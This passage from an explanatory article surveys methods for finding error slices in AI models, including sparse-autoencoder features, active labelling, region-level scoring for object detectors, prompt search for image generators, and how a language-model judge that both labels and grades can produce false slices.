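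Zeng and colleagues also used the weaknesses for training. They generated problems for the weak skills of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, and trained it on them. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose 2.5 times as much as when it was trained on problems generated for mathematical reasoning in general.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

EvalTree's labels describe what a question requires, which may differ from what the evaluated model represents. A *sparse autoencoder* takes attributes from the model itself. At each layer, a language model represents every word or word fragment as a vector *z*, whose individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. The autoencoder converts *z* into a much longer list *h* and then rebuilds *z* from it:

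$$h=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_E^{\top}z),\qquad \hat z=W_D^{\top}h.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few non-zero entries in *h*. Each entry, or *feature*, may then correspond to one concept, and another language model can label the feature after reading texts in which it is active. *FailSAE* (2026) uses the same construction to predict failures of vision-language models, with 49,152 features from the part that processes images.

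Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these features to find weaknesses. If *s_c,i* is the average activation of feature *c* on question *i* and *mᵢ* is the model's score on that question, the score for the feature is

$$\chi_c=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}.$$

Suppose a feature for dates has activations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. The feature's score is then 0.4, although the model answered two of the three correctly. There is no need to divide the questions into clusters, and each question can count towards many features. *BehaviorBox* (2025) similarly uses sparse-autoencoder features to find the kinds of text on which one language model does better than another.

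Bohacek and colleagues applied the score to five open models with two to eight billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest-scoring features included those labelled date formats, palindromes, addition and polite refusals. The scores were stable when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the questions.

A feature with a stable score can still have a misleading label. One low-scoring feature was labelled as being about adjusting the contrast of photographs, but the model processes only text, and the feature responded to material such as image-editing scripts. A low score can also mean that the feature is active on hard questions, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. This is the same difficulty as separating the effect of a missing chest drain from that of an older scanner. A low score for "polite refusals" does not show that the model refuses badly, because the score measures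 performance on whatever benchmark questions activate the feature. If the model does not represent a concept, no feature can reveal a weakness on that concept.

Sparse-autoencoder features are easier for people to interpret than the original activation vectors, but they do not necessarily predict errors better. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small correctly filled in a name at the end of a sentence about 80% of the time. A classifier that used 100 features predicted the model's failures with an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.929 for one that used the 768 numbers in the original vector.

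The attribute people see in a group of errors may not be what causes them. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports that features could predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions across eight datasets, but that many were entangled with the format, the topic or the structure of the answer choices. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) finds that features that seem to represent reasoning may respond to particular words. A developer who finds a "reasoning" slice should therefore reword the questions and check whether the errors remain.

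### Asking a person which errors belong together

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses two mistakes by GPT-5 to introduce the idea of asking a person whether two errors show the same pattern. GPT-5 answered "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, and "South" when asked which way someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go. The pattern might be that the model treats colder places as more northern.

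Their procedure starts with a few examples that a person has marked as inside or outside a slice. A classifier trained on these examples selects the next one for the person to check, often the one with the least certain prediction. The cycle repeats until the person has checked a fixed number of examples.

The experiments used online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language. The slices came from labels already in the dataset, such as "female", "christian" and "disagree", so the researchers could simulate the person's answers. They represented each comment by a late-layer embedding from Llama 3.1 8B or by sparse-autoencoder features from the same model. The best results for "disagree", with roughly 12,500 comments available for labelling, were:

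| Representation | Slice classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Embedding | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The features helped the simpler classifier but not the neural network, which needed careful tuning. Asking for labels on uncertain comments worked better than asking for labels on random ones. Slices about identity, such as "christian", needed only a few hundred labels with the simpler classifier, probably because the comments share distinctive words. The "disagree" and "sad" slices improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels.

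These accuracies are hard to interpret because the paper does not report how common each slice is. If 80% of comments were outside the "disagree" slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. The table also gives the highest test accuracy each setup reached, which tends to overstate how well they all perform. The experiment measures how quickly a classifier learns to recognise a slice that someone has already defined, not whether the language model makes more errors on that slice or whether the procedure would find one nobody had thought of.

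### Several errors in one photograph

For an object detector, the error slices a method finds can depend on whether it counts errors by photograph or by object. Suppose a detector misses 5% of objects at random. A photograph with two objects has a 10% chance of containing a miss, while one with 20 objects has a 64% chance. A method that marks a photograph as wrong if it contains any error would report "crowded scenes" as an error slice, even though the detector is no more likely to miss any given object in a crowded scene.

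GH-ESD, a method by Zhang, Wang and colleagues that tests written hypotheses such as "bicycle at night", avoids this by scoring each region of an image separately. In a test with one hypothesis, "faces partially hidden by objects", its precision-at-10 was 0.80 when it scored regions and 0.60 when it scored whole images.

To evaluate the method, its creators built GESD, a benchmark of about 12,000 photographs, and collected the errors that four detectors and a segmentation model made on them. Three researchers examined these errors and defined 21 slices each for detection and segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices. The detectors are older designs, published between 2015 and 2022.

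On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.28 for FACTS, which clusters embeddings. But the researchers adapted FACTS by marking whole photographs as wrong, so the comparison does not show how well FACTS would do with embeddings of single objects. On Waterbirds, where each image has one label, GH-ESD, FACTS and Domino all scored 1.00.

The hypothesis "dumpsters that look like trucks" passed GH-ESD's trend test, but "very distant cars" failed because errors did not rise consistently with how well the description fit. A version of the test that uses rank correlation instead of the steepest slope did about as well (an F1 score of 0.78 compared with 0.77) and remained stable after a correction for multiple tests, so chance patterns that pass the test may be less of a problem in practice.

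Hypotheses that a language model wrote from general knowledge scored 0.62 on their own, while those based on descriptions of the photographs scored 0.21. Much of the method's success on this benchmark therefore came from finding failures that a language model could list without seeing the data. The benchmark may favour such hypotheses because people defined its slices.

The researchers also used one of the slices to improve a detector, retraining it with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by a person. Its average precision (a standard detection score) for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on bicycle photographs raised it to 28.6.

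### Searching prompts for an image generator

A developer can test an image generator on rare combinations of objects and attributes as often as on common ones. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for the smallest combinations that make a generator fail. Their method starts with 758 objects, such as "zebra", and adds up to two of 437 attributes, such as "sitting". The generator makes 25 images for each prompt, and a vision-language model (Qwen2-VL-72B) answers multiple-choice questions about the object and its attributes. A prompt counts as an error slice if its success rate is below 80%.

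If "zebra" fails, the search skips "sitting zebra" and every other prompt that builds on it. This assumes that extra attributes make a prompt harder. There are exceptions, since "a red strawberry" may be easier than "a strawberry", but Chen and colleagues consider them rare. Without this rule, the search would have to cover about 7.4 million prompts. The table shows how many of the tested prompts failed for two older generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo:

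| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 162 of 758 (21%) | 91 of 758 (12%) |
| Object and one attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 of 150,170 (72%) |
| Object and two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 of 889,487 (37%) |
| Total | 247,430 of 439,467 (56%) | 439,942 of 1,040,415 (42%) |

SDXL Turbo has more error slices in total because it failed less often on short prompts, so the search tested more long ones. The total is therefore a poor way to compare generators. It also doesn't show how often users would encounter these failures, since they rarely request images such as a sitting zebra.

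The judge's mistakes also make the totals uncertain. It agreed with people on 96% of objects, but on only 84% or 86% of attributes (the paper gives both figures). Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 4% of correctly drawn objects and 16% of correctly drawn attributes, and the success rate is the share of the judge's answers that match the prompt. A perfect generator would then score 90% on prompts with one attribute and pass. But if the judge recognised a particular attribute only 60% of the time, the score would be 78%, and every object with that attribute would appear to fail. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tested on each attribute with about 300 objects on average, so one badly judged attribute could create hundreds of false slices.

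The paper's definition leaves open whether all the judge's answers must match for an image to succeed. If they must, the numbers look worse, because even a perfect generator would score about 81% with one attribute and 68% with two. Chance adds more errors, since a prompt with a true success rate of 85% would score below 80% in about one in six sets of 25 images.

Chen and colleagues also looked at two newer generators from 2024, SD3.5 Large Turbo and Flux.1-dev, but only through individual examples. SD3.5 often drew a red tomato when the prompt asked for a pink one.

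### When one model labels and grades

An image generator's prompt specifies the attributes, so only the grading can go wrong. With a chatbot, a language model may infer the attributes of each request and also grade the answers. Let *e* be the true share of bad answers in a group, *f* the share of good answers that the judge rejects, and *g* the share of bad answers that it accepts. The measured error rate is

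$$e_{\text{measured}}=e\,(1-g)+(1-e)\,f.$$

If the judge wrongly marks good answers as errors more often in one group of requests, that group can look like an error slice even though the chatbot does equally well on every group. When the judge also labels the requests, the same misunderstanding can lead it to mark good answers as errors and put those requests under one label.

Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of 1,000 requests well, whatever their type. Of these requests, 100 are complaints and another 100 are sarcastic jokes. The judge takes the jokes literally, labels them "complaint", and rejects half of the good answers to them because they do not address a complaint. It makes no other mistakes:

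| Label from the judge | Requests | Truly bad answers | Answers marked bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Complaint" | 200 | 20 (10%) | 65 (32.5%) |
| Other | 800 | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) |

The developer would see a gap of 22.5 points and might train the chatbot on more complaints, even though it already handles complaints as well as other requests. Testing the slice on new requests guards against a chance result but not against this mistake, because the judge would misread the new jokes too.

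In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues compared two small models from 2024 on 10,000 real user requests, using GPT-4o mini to label the skill each request needed and choose the better answer. GPT-4o mini also selected the held-back requests for testing each weakness, so a consistent misreading could have gone undetected. They showed it each pair of answers in both orders, but this corrects only for a preference for one position. The MATH results are less exposed to such errors because those problems have known answers.

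GH-ESD's evaluation has a milder version of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the hypotheses and also judged whether they matched the true slices. It rated 74% of GH-ESD's slices as relevant, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. The precision-at-10 scores are better evidence because people decided which errors belonged to each slice.

Human graders can also create false slices. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on one branch about sensitive communication. The branch contained many toxic requests, and GPT-4 appeared weak because voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

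Using a different model to label the requests makes shared mistakes less likely, but the labels still need checking. Even with a person editing the instructions, the slices that Yang and colleagues produced with language models averaged an F1 score of only 59% on real online comments, compared with 92% on artificial test sentences. Finding a better judge is also harder for the best chatbots, because the judge is usually a much stronger model than the ones being judged.

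A developer can test for a false slice by having people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts grade a random sample of answers from inside and outside it. In the example, the graders would find about five bad answers among 50 labelled "complaint", where the judge had marked about 16 as bad. They should also check the labels, because the sarcastic jokes would show what had gone wrong.
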